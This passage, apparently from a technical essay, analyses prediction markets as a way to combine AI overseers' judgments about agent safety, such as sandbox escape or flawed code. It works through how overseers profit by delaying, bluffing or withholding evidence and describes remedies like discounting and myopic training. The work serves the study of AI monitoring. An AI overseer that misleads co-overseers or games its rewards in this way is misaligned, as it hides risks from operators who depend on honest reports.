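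Finally, the theorem assumes a common prior, which two different language models may not have. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) drops this assumption and puts a condition on the traders' evidence instead of on the security. It requires that, for some value *x*, some trader would know in one possible state that the security is worth less than *x*, and in another that it is worth more. The price of any security reaches its true value if the traders are myopic and the condition still holds once they have stopped learning from each other. In the client and server case, neither overseer ever has such knowledge, but a third overseer that ran the two programs together would. The condition can hold early in a market and fail later, so an operator cannot rely on checking it at the start.

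## When an overseer gains by waiting or misleading

An overseer that will trade more than once has to consider what its first trade reveals to the others, because it may earn more if they learn that information later. Ostrovsky's theorem allows for this kind of strategic trading and still guarantees that the price of a separable security ends up reflecting everything the traders know together, but only if trading can go on forever.

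### A market with three moves

Suppose an agent can escape from its sandbox only if two safeguards have both failed. Overseer A inspects one and overseer B inspects the other. Each safeguard has failed with probability 0.5, independently of the other. The security pays 1 if both have failed, so the market opens at 0.25. A trades first, then B, then A again, and payments follow the logarithmic rule with *b* = 1.

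If A finds that its safeguard has failed, its estimate is 0.5. If A immediately moves the price there, its expected earnings are ½ ln(0.5/0.25) + ½ ln(0.5/0.75) = 0.14. B then knows both facts and moves the price to 0 or 1, so A can earn nothing on the third move.

Suppose that A leaves the price at 0.25 and that B learns nothing from this. B moves the price to 0.5 if its own safeguard has failed and to 0 if it has not. If A's safeguard has failed, then half the time B's has too, and A can move the price from 0.5 to 1 and earn ln 2 = 0.69. Waiting is therefore worth 0.35 on average. If A's safeguard is intact, A knows that the security is worth nothing. It earns ln(1/0.75) = 0.29 by trading at once and, by the same reasoning, an average of 0.35 by waiting.

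| What A finds | A trades at once | A waits |
|---|---|---|
| Its safeguard has failed | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Its safeguard is intact | 0.29 | 0.35 |

These figures assume that B treats A's silence as uninformative. B is right to do so, because A does better by waiting no matter what it has found. If A waited only after finding a failure, B could infer the failure from A's silence.

The operator pays the two overseers a total of 0.56 on average for moving the price from 0.25 to the truth, whether or not A waits. If A trades at once, it gets 0.22 of this on average and B gets 0.35. If A waits, these amounts are reversed. B's fact is worth more to someone who already knows A's fact, so A gains if B trades before learning A's fact.

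A can do much better by lying to a B that trusts it. Suppose A finds its safeguard intact but moves the price to 0.5, as if it had failed. If B's safeguard has failed, B concludes that both have and moves the price to 1. A then moves it to 0. Under the logarithmic rule, A's gain from this correction is unlimited, since B gave the true outcome zero probability. If the operator accepts only forecasts between 0.01 and 0.99, A loses 0.41 on the first move and has an even chance of earning 4.60 on the third. A's expected total is 1.89, compared with about 0.3 for honesty or silence. When the bluff works, the price after B's move is 0.99, although the agent cannot get out.

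A gains nothing from the opposite lie here. If A's safeguard has failed and A pretends it is intact, B leaves the price near 0 regardless of what B has found, so A learns nothing from B's move.

A more suspicious B would trust the first price less. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) analysed the same game with coins. They allowed A only to trade honestly or to bluff by acting as if it had the result that raises the price. In the equilibrium they found, A bluffs one time in three when it has an intact safeguard. When B has a failed safeguard, it allows for this and moves the price only from 0.5 to 0.75. With an intact safeguard, A's expected payoff is then 0.29 whether it bluffs or not.

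Silence is worth more than that, so A would choose it if it could. Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, give a formula for how B can respond to any first price *r* so that A has no better option than silence. Applied to this example, a B with a failed safeguard moves the price to 3*r*/(1 + 2*r*). A's expected total is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{16(1-r)(1+2r)}{9}$$

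whatever it has found. This is largest at *r* = 0.25, the opening price.

### Different files or the same file

Whether overseers hurry or wait depends on how their observations are related. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues proved two opposite results for the LMSR.

The first is about observations that are independent given the answer, which means that once the answer is known, one overseer's observation doesn't help predict another's. In their example, a manufacturer used either good or bad materials, and several customers each see whether their own unit breaks in its first month. A unit has a 1% chance of breaking with good materials and a 10% chance with bad ones. When observations are independent in this way, trading honestly at the first opportunity is an equilibrium, and it is the only one in any market with a fixed number of trades. The result requires every observation to carry some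 information and different observations to lead to different estimates.

The second result covers observations that are unconditionally independent and together influence the answer, as votes do in an election. If every observation matters whatever the others are, and some overseer trades more than once, it is not an equilibrium for all overseers to trade honestly at their first opportunity. In an endless market, no equilibrium reveals all the overseers' information after a finite number of trades. If one did, the second-to-last overseer to reveal something could bluff instead, let the last one respond, and then profit by correcting the price.

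Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami had separately reached a similar conclusion. According to Chen, Reeves and colleagues in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, the pair studied markets that never end, with two traders whose signals are independent, and showed that honest trading is not generally an equilibrium. "It could happen quite widely that bluffing is profitable," Sami said in the University of Michigan's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*.

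The two results differ because A's disclosure affects B's profit differently in each case. When both observations are clues to the same answer, A's clue also helps to predict B's, so B's observation is less surprising and B earns less from it. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues show that B's expected payment equals the uncertainty about B's observation that remains after A's move, minus a constant, so A does best by revealing everything. When the observations are independent, A's disclosure does not make B's observation easier to predict, and it can make it more decisive.

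Clues of the first kind have another advantage. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues show that B can correctly combine A's probability with its own evidence without knowing what A looked at or how reliable it is. B only has to know that A was honest and that their evidence is independent given the answer. This removes much of the difficulty the log overseer faced in the payments case, where it had to work out why the price had risen and fallen.

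An operator cannot tell from the wording of a question which situation it is in. Suppose a security pays 1 if a code change contains a fatal flaw. In one market, A and B read different files, each with an even chance of containing a fatal flaw, and the overseers never miss one. In another, they read the same file, which also has an even chance of containing a fatal flaw. Each notices a flaw with probability 0.8, independently of the other, and neither raises false alarms. The order is again A, B, A, and B treats A's silence as uninformative.

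| | A found a flaw: trades at once | A found a flaw: waits | A found nothing: trades at once | A found nothing: waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different files | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Same file | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

When overseers A and B have different files, this is the safeguard market with the answers reversed. If A finds a fatal flaw, it earns more by waiting until B has traded. If B would trust A's first trade, A earns even more by first trading as if its file had no flaw. When both have the same file, B may well find the flaw too and take the payment, so A trades quickly.

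People usually use several overseers because there is too much material for one, but dividing the material among them makes waiting profitable.

### Substitutes and complements

Much real evidence fits neither description exactly. Chen and Waggoner, in *Informational Substitutes*, give definitions that cover the cases in between. Let *V*(*A*) be the score that an overseer expects if it sees signal *A* and states its true belief, and let *V*(*A*, *B*) be the score it expects if it sees both *A* and *B*. Two signals are substitutes if each is worth less the more one knows of the other:

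$$V(A',B) - V(A') \ge V(A,B) - V(A)$$

for every signal *A*′ that contains only part of the information in *A*, and likewise with the two signals exchanged. They are complements if the inequality runs the other way. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and neither number shows this by itself.

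The definition has three versions, which differ in what counts as part of a signal. In the weak version, one knows either the whole signal or nothing about it. The moderate version adds any fixed summary of the signal, such as whether a number is even. The strong version also allows summaries with a random element. Analyzing markets requires the strong version because a trader can reveal part of what it knows, or choose at random whether to be honest or bluff.

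Chen and Waggoner prove that if traders' signals are strong substitutes, all the traders rush to reveal what they know in every equilibrium, whatever the order of trading. If the signals are strong complements, the traders all delay for as long as they can. Both results exclude ties and assume that traders can work out each other's signals from honest trades. If the signals are not strong substitutes, some order of trading has no equilibrium in which everyone rushes. Likewise, if the signals are not strong complements, some order has no equilibrium in which everyone delays.

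The order A, B, A shows why. The final price reflects both signals, so the traders' combined expected profit is fixed, and A maximises its own profit by minimising B's. If A first reveals *A*′, B can earn at most *V*(*A*′, *B*) − *V*(*A*′), so A chooses the *A*′ that makes this difference smallest. A does this by revealing everything if the signals are substitutes and nothing if they are complements.

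An overseer can also have reason to trade early on part of its evidence and hold back the rest. Suppose two overseers have both read the same test report, and each has also read one of the two programs in the client and server case. A market covers both the test result and whether the message formats match. Each overseer wants to trade on the report before the other does, but has no reason to hurry with what it knows about its program. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, mention an earlier result of theirs that the owner of even a single bit may want to release part of it immediately and the rest at the end.

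Less is known about the equilibria in such mixed cases. Gao and colleagues studied the order A, B, A when A has only two possible observations. If an equilibrium exists, A follows one of three strategies on its first move: it reveals everything, it reveals nothing, or, after one of the two observations, it is honest only some of the time and otherwise trades as it would after the other. They also give an example of mixed evidence in which immediate honesty is an equilibrium.

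For AI overseers, the most likely substitutes are repeated judgments of the same thing, such as several models rating one transcript, several monitors watching one action, or several runs of an unreliable test. The most likely complements are facts about different parts of a system that matter only in combination, which Gao and colleagues compare to the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. In the payments case, the deleted check, the gateway and the side route are complements. The steps of a harmful plan are also complements if each overseer sees one step and each step looks innocent.

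Repeated judgments are safe substitutes only if the overseers' errors are independent, and language models often make the same mistakes. For example, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that language-model traders fail together on hard questions. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, analyzed how correlated errors affect traders who forecast a quantity from normally distributed signals. Under the logarithmic rule, traders are honest and prompt if the correlation is weak, but not if it is strongly positive or strongly negative. Under the quadratic rule, another common proper scoring rule, a trader that forecasts more than once never does best by being honest and prompt.

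An example from the same paper shows how linked errors can make waiting worthwhile. Every signal about a quantity *x* is equally likely to be *x* + ε or *x* − ε. Anyone who has seen both values can average them to get *x* exactly. An expert sees one signal on Sunday, the public sees one on Monday, and the expert sees another on Tuesday. If the expert reveals its signal on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of knowing *x* on Monday. If the expert waits, it has a 75% chance of being able to announce *x* on Tuesday.

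### When agreement can be trusted

Complements also make agreement less trustworthy. In the client and server case, the overseers immediately agree on 0.5, although their combined evidence is enough to determine the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck call this false consensus and prove it cannot happen when the overseers' evidence is independent given the answer.

Their proof uses the fact that, under the logarithmic rule, an overseer's expected payment for an honest trade equals the average amount by which its evidence reduces the remaining uncertainty about the answer. In information theory, this quantity is the conditional mutual information between the evidence and the answer, given everything revealed so far. Let *I* stand for it, *W* for the answer, $X_i$ for overseer *i*'s evidence and *H* for the history of trades. Suppose that none of the *n* overseers could now expect more than ε from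 an honest trade. Then

$$I(X_1,\dots,X_n;W\mid H)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;W\mid H)\;\le\; n\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the information still missing from the price. The first inequality holds because the pieces of evidence are substitutes after any history of trades, so together they are worth no more than the sum of their separate values. With three overseers and ε = 0.01, the missing information is at most 0.03, compared with 0.69 for a yes-or-no question at even odds before anyone has revealed anything. In the client and server case, ε is zero, but the missing information is the full 0.69.

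The bound doesn't depend on how precisely the overseers report. It holds even if each says only whether its estimate is high, medium or low compared with that of an outsider who has seen all the reports. This is useful for language models, which may give rounded or noisy probabilities.

The condition concerns what overseers could still earn, but an operator sees only the price. The price can stop moving because no overseer has anything to add or because one is withholding information. Overseers have no reason to withhold information if their evidence is independent given the answer, but the operator can rely on this only if they know the evidence is independent in that way.

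### Delay and deadlines

This is consistent with Ostrovsky's theorem. The safeguard security is separable because it pays in only one state, and in the three-move market the price reaches the truth on the last move. More generally, an overseer gains nothing by waiting at its last opportunity to trade, so it trades honestly then. If the others can read its trades, the final price reflects everything the overseers know, even when their pieces of evidence are complements.

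Gao and colleagues worked out when overseers reveal their evidence in markets of fixed length, assuming that the evidence is independent and that every observation always matters. In every equilibrium, each overseer stays silent until the overseer whose last turn comes just before its own has taken that turn. If three overseers take turns for ten rounds, the second and third reveal nothing in the first nine, so after 27 trades the price contains at most the first overseer's evidence. The rest arrives in the last two trades, so the operator gets no more information from ten rounds than from one.

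If overseers can choose when to trade, Gao and colleagues expect all of them to wait until the final moments. The outcome then depends on how the operator handles trades that arrive at the same time.

Real oversight has deadlines. An operator deciding whether to interrupt an agent mid-task needs a good price now, and the price in the ninth round may come too late to be of much use. The operator could schedule the last round just before the deadline, but then nobody would have time to question a late trade.

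### Remedies and what they cost

Chen and Waggoner show that, in general, no scoring rule turns complements into substitutes. To remove the incentive to wait or mislead, the operator therefore has to change how it rewards overseers over time, when they trade, or how it trains them.

**Discounting later trades.** Dimitrov and Sami proposed charging traders for late trades. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues developed this into a discounted LMSR, which multiplies all payments by a factor δ below 1 after each pair of trades. They prove that with two traders whose signals are independent, the price approaches the pooled estimate exponentially fast in every equilibrium. If $D_n$ is the information still missing after *n* trades, their bound amounts to

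$$D_n \le D_0\,(1+\hat C)^{-n\ln\delta/(4\ln\hat C)}.$$

Here $\hat C$ measures how strongly the signals complement each other. It is the lowest value during the game of the ratio of what the two signals are worth separately to what they are worth together. In the safeguard market, this ratio starts at 0.77. If $\hat C$ is 0.75 and δ is 0.9, the bound halves about every 14 trades. Ostrovsky's theorem does not provide this kind of estimate, though an operator would seldom know $\hat C$.

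Traders may still bluff in this market. In the safeguard example with forecasts between 0.01 and 0.99, A gains by bluffing unless the operator cuts the payment for the third move by about 70%. Ban argues that the problem arises because the discounted LMSR applies the same discount to the old forecast's score and the new one's. In his version, the discount on each score depends on when that forecast was made. Under fairly mild conditions, a steep enough discount leads traders to report honestly and promptly, unless their signals are perfectly correlated given the answer, as they are in the Sunday example.

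Discounting penalizes late evidence. An overseer that spends an hour running tests earns less than one that skims the code, even if the tests produce better evidence. An operator that discounts steeply enough to stop bluffing may also discourage careful work.

**One trade each.** An overseer that trades only once has no later profit to protect, so under a market scoring rule such as the LMSR it trades honestly. This doesn't hold for every subsidised design. Chen, Reeves and colleagues show that in a dynamic parimutuel market, a trader may hold back even on its only trade if it expects better-informed traders to follow. The drawback of a single trade under the LMSR is that the overseer can't respond to what it learns afterwards. In the payments case, a log overseer that had to trade first would put the probability at 0.45 and could not trade again once the price suggested that a check was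 missing. The result would then depend on whether the others could work out from 0.45 that there was a side route.

The operator also has to set the trading order rather than leave it to the overseers. When Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues let one of two traders with independent signals decide who goes first, that trader always let the other go first. Ban considers a less strict rule that lets overseers trade repeatedly but pays each one only its lowest score, so a second trade can never raise its payment. Overseers then trade once, when it suits them, and the price doesn't reflect anything they learn later.

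**Changing the order.** If A trades only after B, the safeguard market reaches the truth in two moves. An operator that knows which overseer's evidence depends most on the others' can put that overseer last. In the payments case, the log overseer is the natural choice, but the operator would have to know in advance that the logs would depend on the other evidence in this way. The order also affects pay. In the safeguard market, the second overseer earns 0.35 on average and the first earns 0.22, although their evidence is equally important.

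The operator could instead pay every overseer the score of the final price. Nobody would then gain by misleading the others, since a worse final price lowers everyone's payment. Ban objects that traders would have no reason to be prompt and that people who know nothing could join and collect the same payment. The second objection matters less for AI overseers, because the operator decides who is on the panel. But an overseer that contributes nothing still earns the same as the rest, so the payment is a poor signal for training.

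**Myopic training.** An operator can try training AI overseers to ignore later trades, which is hardly possible with people. The operator would reward each trade only with that trade's own payment, so a profit on the third move would never reinforce a bluff on the first. Myopic traders reveal everything in a finite number of rounds if the security is separable, so this training would remove the delay without reducing payments for late evidence.

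It is hard to make sure that training has this effect. If the operator keeps whichever version of a model earned the most over whole markets, it selects for withholding again, even though it rewarded each trade separately. A model that can plan may also work out that waiting earns more, particularly if it is instructed to maximise its total earnings. The operator can test for this by giving an overseer the same evidence twice, once with a later turn to trade and once without. A myopic overseer would make the same first trade both times.

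## Overseers who reason imperfectly or must pay to look

The guarantees so far apply to ideal reasoners, who share the same exact starting probabilities, update them without error and already have their evidence when trading starts. Language models are unlikely to fit this description. They may have no good basis for an exact probability, and finding anything out takes them computing time. They can also misread what another overseer's trade implies.

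### Vague odds and a stalled price

Suppose three overseers each run one check on an agent's work, and the security pays 1 if at least two checks find a problem. This question is separable. If everyone knows that each check independently finds a problem half the time, an overseer who finds one estimates 0.75 and an overseer who finds nothing estimates 0.25, so the first trade reveals what the first trader found.

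Now suppose the overseers have never dealt with this kind of agent. They know only that the rate is the same for all three checks and lies between 25% and 75%. An overseer that finds a problem can justify any estimate from 0.44 to 0.94, and one that finds nothing can justify any estimate from 0.06 to 0.56.

Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2024), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, study traders who dislike it. Each trader has a set of priors and judges every trade by the prior under which that trade does worst. If any of its priors supports the current price, the trader leaves the price unchanged, because moving it would lose money under that prior, while leaving it unchanged earns zero under all of them. Otherwise, the trader moves the price only as far as the nearest estimate that one of its priors supports.

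If the three-check market opens at 0.5, the first overseer repeats that price whatever it has found. The others learn nothing from this and do the same, so the price stays at 0.5 even if all three checks found a problem. If the market opens at 0.6, an overseer that found nothing lowers the price to 0.56, while one that found a problem leaves it at 0.6. The next overseer can then infer what the first one found, and the price eventually reaches the truth. The choice of opening price can therefore determine whether the market works, even when the operator choosing it knows nothing about the agent. The opening price does not affect the forecast of a myopic trader who reasons with exact probabilities.

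Galanis and colleagues were thinking of unfamiliar events such as the Brexit referendum, where one prediction market closed at a 15% chance of "leave" although the polls averaged 48% to 46%. Overseers would also have little past experience to draw on when facing a new kind of AI misbehaviour.

### Strongly separable securities

A security is strongly separable if no set of priors can stall its price in this way. This demanding condition requires that, whenever the price might still be wrong, there is at least one still-possible situation in which some trader would know for certain that the price is wrong and in which direction. The three-check question fails this condition because one check can never settle whether the answer is above or below 0.5.

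An operator could instead pay 4 if the first check found a problem, plus 2 if the second did, plus 1 if the third did. The first overseer then knows whether the value is at least 4 or at most 3, so it cannot find the same price acceptable in both cases. Once its trade reveals which case holds, the second overseer can narrow the remaining values in the same way, and then the third can. The final price shows which checks found a problem. Galanis and colleagues prove that an operator who knows the information structure can always construct a fully revealing security along these lines.

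They also prove that strong separability is the exact condition for full revelation among ambiguity-averse traders. An ambiguity-averse trader who plans ahead may later reject its own plan, so the proof uses an equilibrium in which no trader has a change of plan that it and all its later selves would accept. A strongly separable security reaches its true value in every such equilibrium. For any other security, some market has an equilibrium in which it does not.

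With three or more states, however, only constant securities are strongly separable under every information structure. When traders have exact probabilities, a security that pays in a single state works regardless of who can see what. Under ambiguity there is no such fallback, so the operator has to know what each overseer can observe.

The market will stall in the same way if a language model tends to leave any plausible-looking price alone, whether or not it holds a set of priors. This is easier to test with AI overseers than with people, because an operator can give fresh copies the same evidence and open the market at several different prices. If the final prices differ by more than the overseers' usual random variation, at least one of them does not reflect everything the overseers know.

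### The laboratory test

Galanis and colleagues tested the theory in Paris in 2019 with 288 participants, who traded in pairs for 12 rounds and changed partners after each round. In each round, the pair priced a security whose value depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of 90. One trader learned whether the ball was blue and the other whether it was green, so together they could always work out the colour. They took turns revising the price, starting from 0 or 50, under a market scoring rule. After each trade, the round had a 95% chance of continuing, and rounds lasted between 4 and 21 trades.

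Some participants knew that the urn held 30 balls of each colour. Others knew only ranges, such as 0 to 30 red balls and 20 to 70 each of green and blue. For half the participants, the security paid 100 if the ball was red. This security is separable but not strongly separable. For the other half, the security paid 100 if the ball was red or green. This security is strongly separable, because the trader who knows whether the ball is blue always knows the payoff.

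The table gives one-sided p-values from tests of whether pairs with the vaguer urn finished further from the truth. A small value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

| Opening price | Security pays on | Red ball | Green ball | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red | 0.001 | 0.479 | 0.447 |
| 0 | Red or green | 0.107 | 0.133 | 0.195 |
| 50 | Red | 0.394 | 0.342 | 0.265 |
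| 50 | Red or green | 0.316 | 0.167 | 0.262 |

The only clear gap is in the case where the theory predicts one. There, the median final price was 50 points from the truth with the vaguer urn and 30 points with the known one. Even 30 points is a large error, because the two people could have worked out the answer with certainty.

There is less support for the claim that the opening price matters. When the urn was the vaguer one, the security paid only on red, and the ball was red, the median error was 50 points whether the market opened at 0 or at 50, although the theory predicts trouble only at 0. The experiment found a difference between the two opening prices only for blue balls, where the market that opened at 50 did worse, at the 10% significance level. Also, red balls made up exactly a third of the known urn but at most a third of the vaguer one, so a participant who guessed the middle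 of the range would have thought red less likely in the vaguer urn. This might explain part of the main result even if participants were not averse to ambiguity.

### Paying for evidence

A small change in the overseers' access can destroy separability. For example, the client and server question stops being separable if the only overseer that can read both programs loses access to either one.

*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, by Galanis and Mikhalishchev, shows that traders can sometimes fix this themselves. Before each trade, a trader may buy a signal about the state, and more informative signals cost more. For an AI overseer, buying a signal could mean running a test or using more computing time on a file. The symbol κ stands for the costs of all the available signals. A security is κ-separable if, whenever the traders would otherwise be stuck at a price while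 still uncertain about the security's value, at least one of them can gain on its next trade alone by buying a signal. The price of a κ-separable security reaches the security's true value in every Nash equilibrium. If a security is not κ-separable, there is a prior and an equilibrium in which the price does not reach that value.

Suppose a security pays the number of failed safeguards out of three, each of which fails half the time. One overseer knows only whether that number is odd or even, and another knows only whether all three safeguards are in the same condition. Each estimates 1.5 whatever it has seen, so the price stays at 1.5.

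In Galanis and Mikhalishchev's version of this example, a signal costs *c* times the uncertainty it is expected to remove. Nobody buys when *c* is above 4.5. Just below that level, the second overseer starts buying a signal when all the safeguards are in the same condition, because it then has to choose between 0 and 3 and has the most to gain. Its price then moves, and the first overseer can infer that the number is 0 or 3. If the price does not move, the number must be 1 or 2. The first overseer already knows whether the number is odd or even, so it can work out the number in both cases.

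The switch is abrupt because even a weak purchased signal reveals a fact that the second overseer already knew. A poll that averages the two overseers' separate forecasts improves only gradually as *c* falls. Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that, under mild assumptions about costs, a security is κ-separable if and only if the market is more accurate than such a poll under every prior that leaves the value uncertain. In practice, the price would have to move far enough to stand out from the random variation in a language model's forecasts.

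### Why yes-or-no questions are an exception

If a security pays a different amount in every state, it becomes κ-separable once the cost of signals is low enough, whatever the information structure. Nearly all securities have this property, in the sense that payoffs chosen at random would all differ. But a security on whether an output is unsafe pays 1 in every unsafe state and 0 in every safe one. Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that when there are at least two states of each kind, there is an information structure under which the market can fail to aggregate information at any positive signal cost.

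For example, suppose the client and server formats differ in only one case in a thousand, and neither overseer's file changes those odds. Both overseers then estimate the probability of a mismatch at 0.001. Under the logarithmic rule with *b* = 1, an overseer expects to gain at most 0.008 by finding out the answer, compared with 0.69 when the odds are even. If a full check costs 0.01, nobody runs it, and the market misses every mismatch. If checks are cheaper, the same problem still occurs with rarer failures.

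This can't happen when each state has a different payoff, because at most one state's payoff can then be very close to the agreed price. In some other state, an overseer could rule out the state with that payoff. Its estimate would still equal the agreed price, but it would be an average of clearly higher and clearly lower payoffs, so the overseer would have a lot to gain from checking.

An operator could therefore give each state its own payoff, for example 1 if only the client changed, 0.9 if only the server changed, 0.1 if both did and 0 if neither did. Settlement would then require finding out which programs had changed. Alternatively, the operator could raise *b*. With *b* = 10, the check in the example is worth up to 0.08, well above its cost, but the operator's maximum loss is also ten times as large.

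### Free-riding on the price

An overseer that pays for evidence doesn't collect all of the evidence's value. Suppose that none of the three safeguards has failed and the price is 1.5. The first overseer knows that the number of failed safeguards is even. It buys a test that always comes back clean when no safeguard has failed and comes back clean half the time otherwise. The test comes back clean, so the first overseer lowers the price to 1.2. The second overseer knows that the number is 0 or 3. It can tell that the first would not have moved the price if the number were 3, so it moves the price to 0.

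Under the quadratic scoring rule, the first overseer earns 1.5² − 1.2² = 0.81, minus the cost of the test. The second earns 1.2² = 1.44 and doesn't pay for a test. Each overseer therefore wants the other to go first. The theorem guarantees that the price eventually reaches the truth, but it doesn't specify how long the overseers will wait for each other.

An operator could refund the cost of tests. This is easier with AI overseers because the operator can log the tools they use, but it would still have to rely on them to judge which tests are worth running. *MarketBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents as bidders for work, concludes that current agents know too little about what they can produce, and at what cost, to bid reliably.

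### Possibilities an overseer has not considered

An overseer may also fail to see what its evidence bears on. In the payments case, suppose the log overseer has never considered that a gateway might repeat the deleted check. It sees the price rise to 0.8 and then fall to 0.3, and nothing it has thought of explains the fall.

Galanis and Kotronis studied traders like this in 2021. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* summarises their result as showing that a market may fail to reveal everything if traders see a price they cannot explain and still don't become aware of what they had overlooked. A language model almost certainly knows what a gateway is, but the effect is the same if it doesn't think of one while trading. Trade comments, which Chen and colleagues suggested, would probably help more here than a better payment rule.

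### How long agreement takes

Even overseers that have considered everything might need an impractically long exchange of forecasts to agree. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, shows that the number of messages is manageable. Two Bayesians with a common prior who take turns stating their estimates will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

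messages, however much each of them knows.

The proof tracks the average square of the latest estimate. An agent that has just heard the other's estimate can combine it with its own evidence, so its new estimate is at least as well informed as the one it heard. The average square then rises by exactly the average squared gap between the two estimates. As long as the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, each message adds at least δε² to the average square. Since estimates lie between 0 and 1, the average square cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

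For ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 messages, which is tedious for people but feasible for software. Aaronson also shows that if the agents report only high, medium or low, as in Kong and Schoenebeck's result, the bound grows by only a constant factor.

Computing the right messages is much harder. Aaronson gives a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate perfect Bayesians so well that nobody reading the transcript could tell the difference. Its running time doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when ε = δ = 0.1.

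The common prior also matters. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) considers *N* agents that start without a common prior and have to reach one through conversation. Once they have, the paper's worst-case bound on the number of remaining messages is of order $N^7/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$.

None of these bounds concerns accuracy. In the client and server case, for example, the overseers agree before saying anything. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, prove that Bayesians who nearly agree are also close to the pooled estimate if their evidence is made up of substitutes and remains so however far the conversation has narrowed down what each might have seen. They also point out that squared distance is a poor measure of agreement about catastrophes, because it treats forecasts of one in a hundred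 and one in ten billion as close together. Their result also covers logarithmic measures, which treat them as far apart.

### Track records instead of perfect reasoning

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayesian reasoning with a condition on past performance. Two parties discuss a long series of cases, stating forecasts in turn, and learn the true answer at the end of each case. If the gateway overseer is reliable, about 30% of the changes should have turned out to be unsafe among all the cases where the code overseer said 0.8 and the gateway overseer then replied 0.3. An overseer is conversation-calibrated if this holds for every such pair of forecasts in every round of the conversation.

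An operator can check this from its records without knowing how either overseer reasons. Perfect Bayesians with a correct prior pass this check on average, and Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for adjusting any model's forecasts so that they approximately pass. If both parties are conversation-calibrated, over a long enough series they agree to within ε in all but a fraction δ of cases after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This matches Aaronson's bound without assuming a common prior or unrealistic computation. The agreed forecasts also have a lower squared error than either party's initial ones. With *n* parties, the bound is 2*n*/(ε²δ), and it is enough that one party is calibrated with respect to each of the others, and each of them with respect to it.

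Forecasts that improve on the initial ones may still be much less accurate than forecasts based on the pooled evidence. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) closes part of this gap with two conditions. The first strengthens calibration by requiring that, within each group of cases that share the same pair of forecasts, no rule from a chosen class of rules that use only the overseer's own evidence predicts better than the overseer did. The second, the weak learning condition, requires that whenever a rule using everyone's evidence beats a constant forecast, at least one overseer has a rule using only its own evidence that also beats the constant forecast, if only slightly.

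Together, these conditions make the final forecasts at least as accurate, in the long run, as the best pooled rule in the class. Suppose, for example, that neither overseer can improve the final forecasts, but a pooled rule could beat a flat 0.3 on the cases where the forecast was 0.3. By the weak learning condition, one overseer could then also beat the flat 0.3 alone, which contradicts the assumption that neither could improve.

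The weak learning condition holds for linear rules, which add up the pieces of evidence using fixed weights of limited size. How much this guarantees depends on the question. In the earlier market on whether two safeguards have both failed, a constant forecast of 0.25 has a mean squared error of 0.19. The best linear rule reduces this to 0.06, and the pooled evidence would reduce it to zero. In the client and server case, the best linear rule always forecasts 0.5, so the overseers can meet the guarantee without learning anything.

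Collina and colleagues also show that this type of argument needs the weak learning condition. Whenever the condition fails, there are forecasts that neither party can improve alone but that a pooled rule would beat. The conversation is necessary too. In one of their examples, every party's best rule is linear and so is the best pooled rule, yet no formula applied to the parties' separate forecasts can match the pooled rule. In such a case, an operator who averages one forecast from each overseer cannot match the pooled rule by choosing better weights.

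The number of earlier forecasts each overseer sees also matters. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each observe one feature of a case and some earlier agents' forecasts, combine these into the best linear forecast they can, and pass on only that forecast. If each agent sees just one earlier forecast, like an overseer that looks only at the current price, and there are three or more features, no finite chain of agents is guaranteed to match the best linear forecast from all the features. The worst-case error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the chain's length. If each agent sees two earlier forecasts, a suitably designed network matches that forecast exactly, using a number of agents that grows as the square of the number of features. This is a reason to show overseers the history of trades as well as the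 latest price.

Unlike a market, these protocols don't pay anybody, so they rely on the overseers to report honestly. They also need the true answers to a long series of cases, because an overseer can calibrate its forecasts only against known outcomes.

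## What to pay out on when nobody can check the answer

A market on an election can pay its traders soon after the vote, but a market on whether an AI system's plan is deceptive might never be able to, because later events may not reveal the answer. The operator still has to base payments on something, and the overseers will forecast whatever it chooses. The operator could audit a few cases thoroughly and pay only on those, pay on what a person concludes after hearing the arguments, or pay each overseer according to what other overseers report.

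### Auditing a random sample

Suppose the operator audits each case with probability *q*, choosing at random after trading has closed. If it audits a case, it pays the usual market scoring rule payment divided by *q*. Otherwise it pays nothing. When the true answer is *i*, an overseer that changed the forecast expects

$$q\cdot\frac{s_i(r_{\text{new}})-s_i(r_{\text{old}})}{q}+(1-q)\cdot 0=s_i(r_{\text{new}})-s_i(r_{\text{old}}),$$

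which is what it would get if the operator audited everything. In the payments case with *q* = 0.01, the code overseer's move from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 47 or loses 92 if there is an audit, and its expected payment is still 0.19.

Dividing by *q* affects whether an overseer makes the effort to check. Without the division, the code overseer would expect only 0.0019 from its trade, so it would not run a check that costs 0.01. The division isn't needed for honesty, because shrinking every payment by the same factor leaves the best report unchanged.

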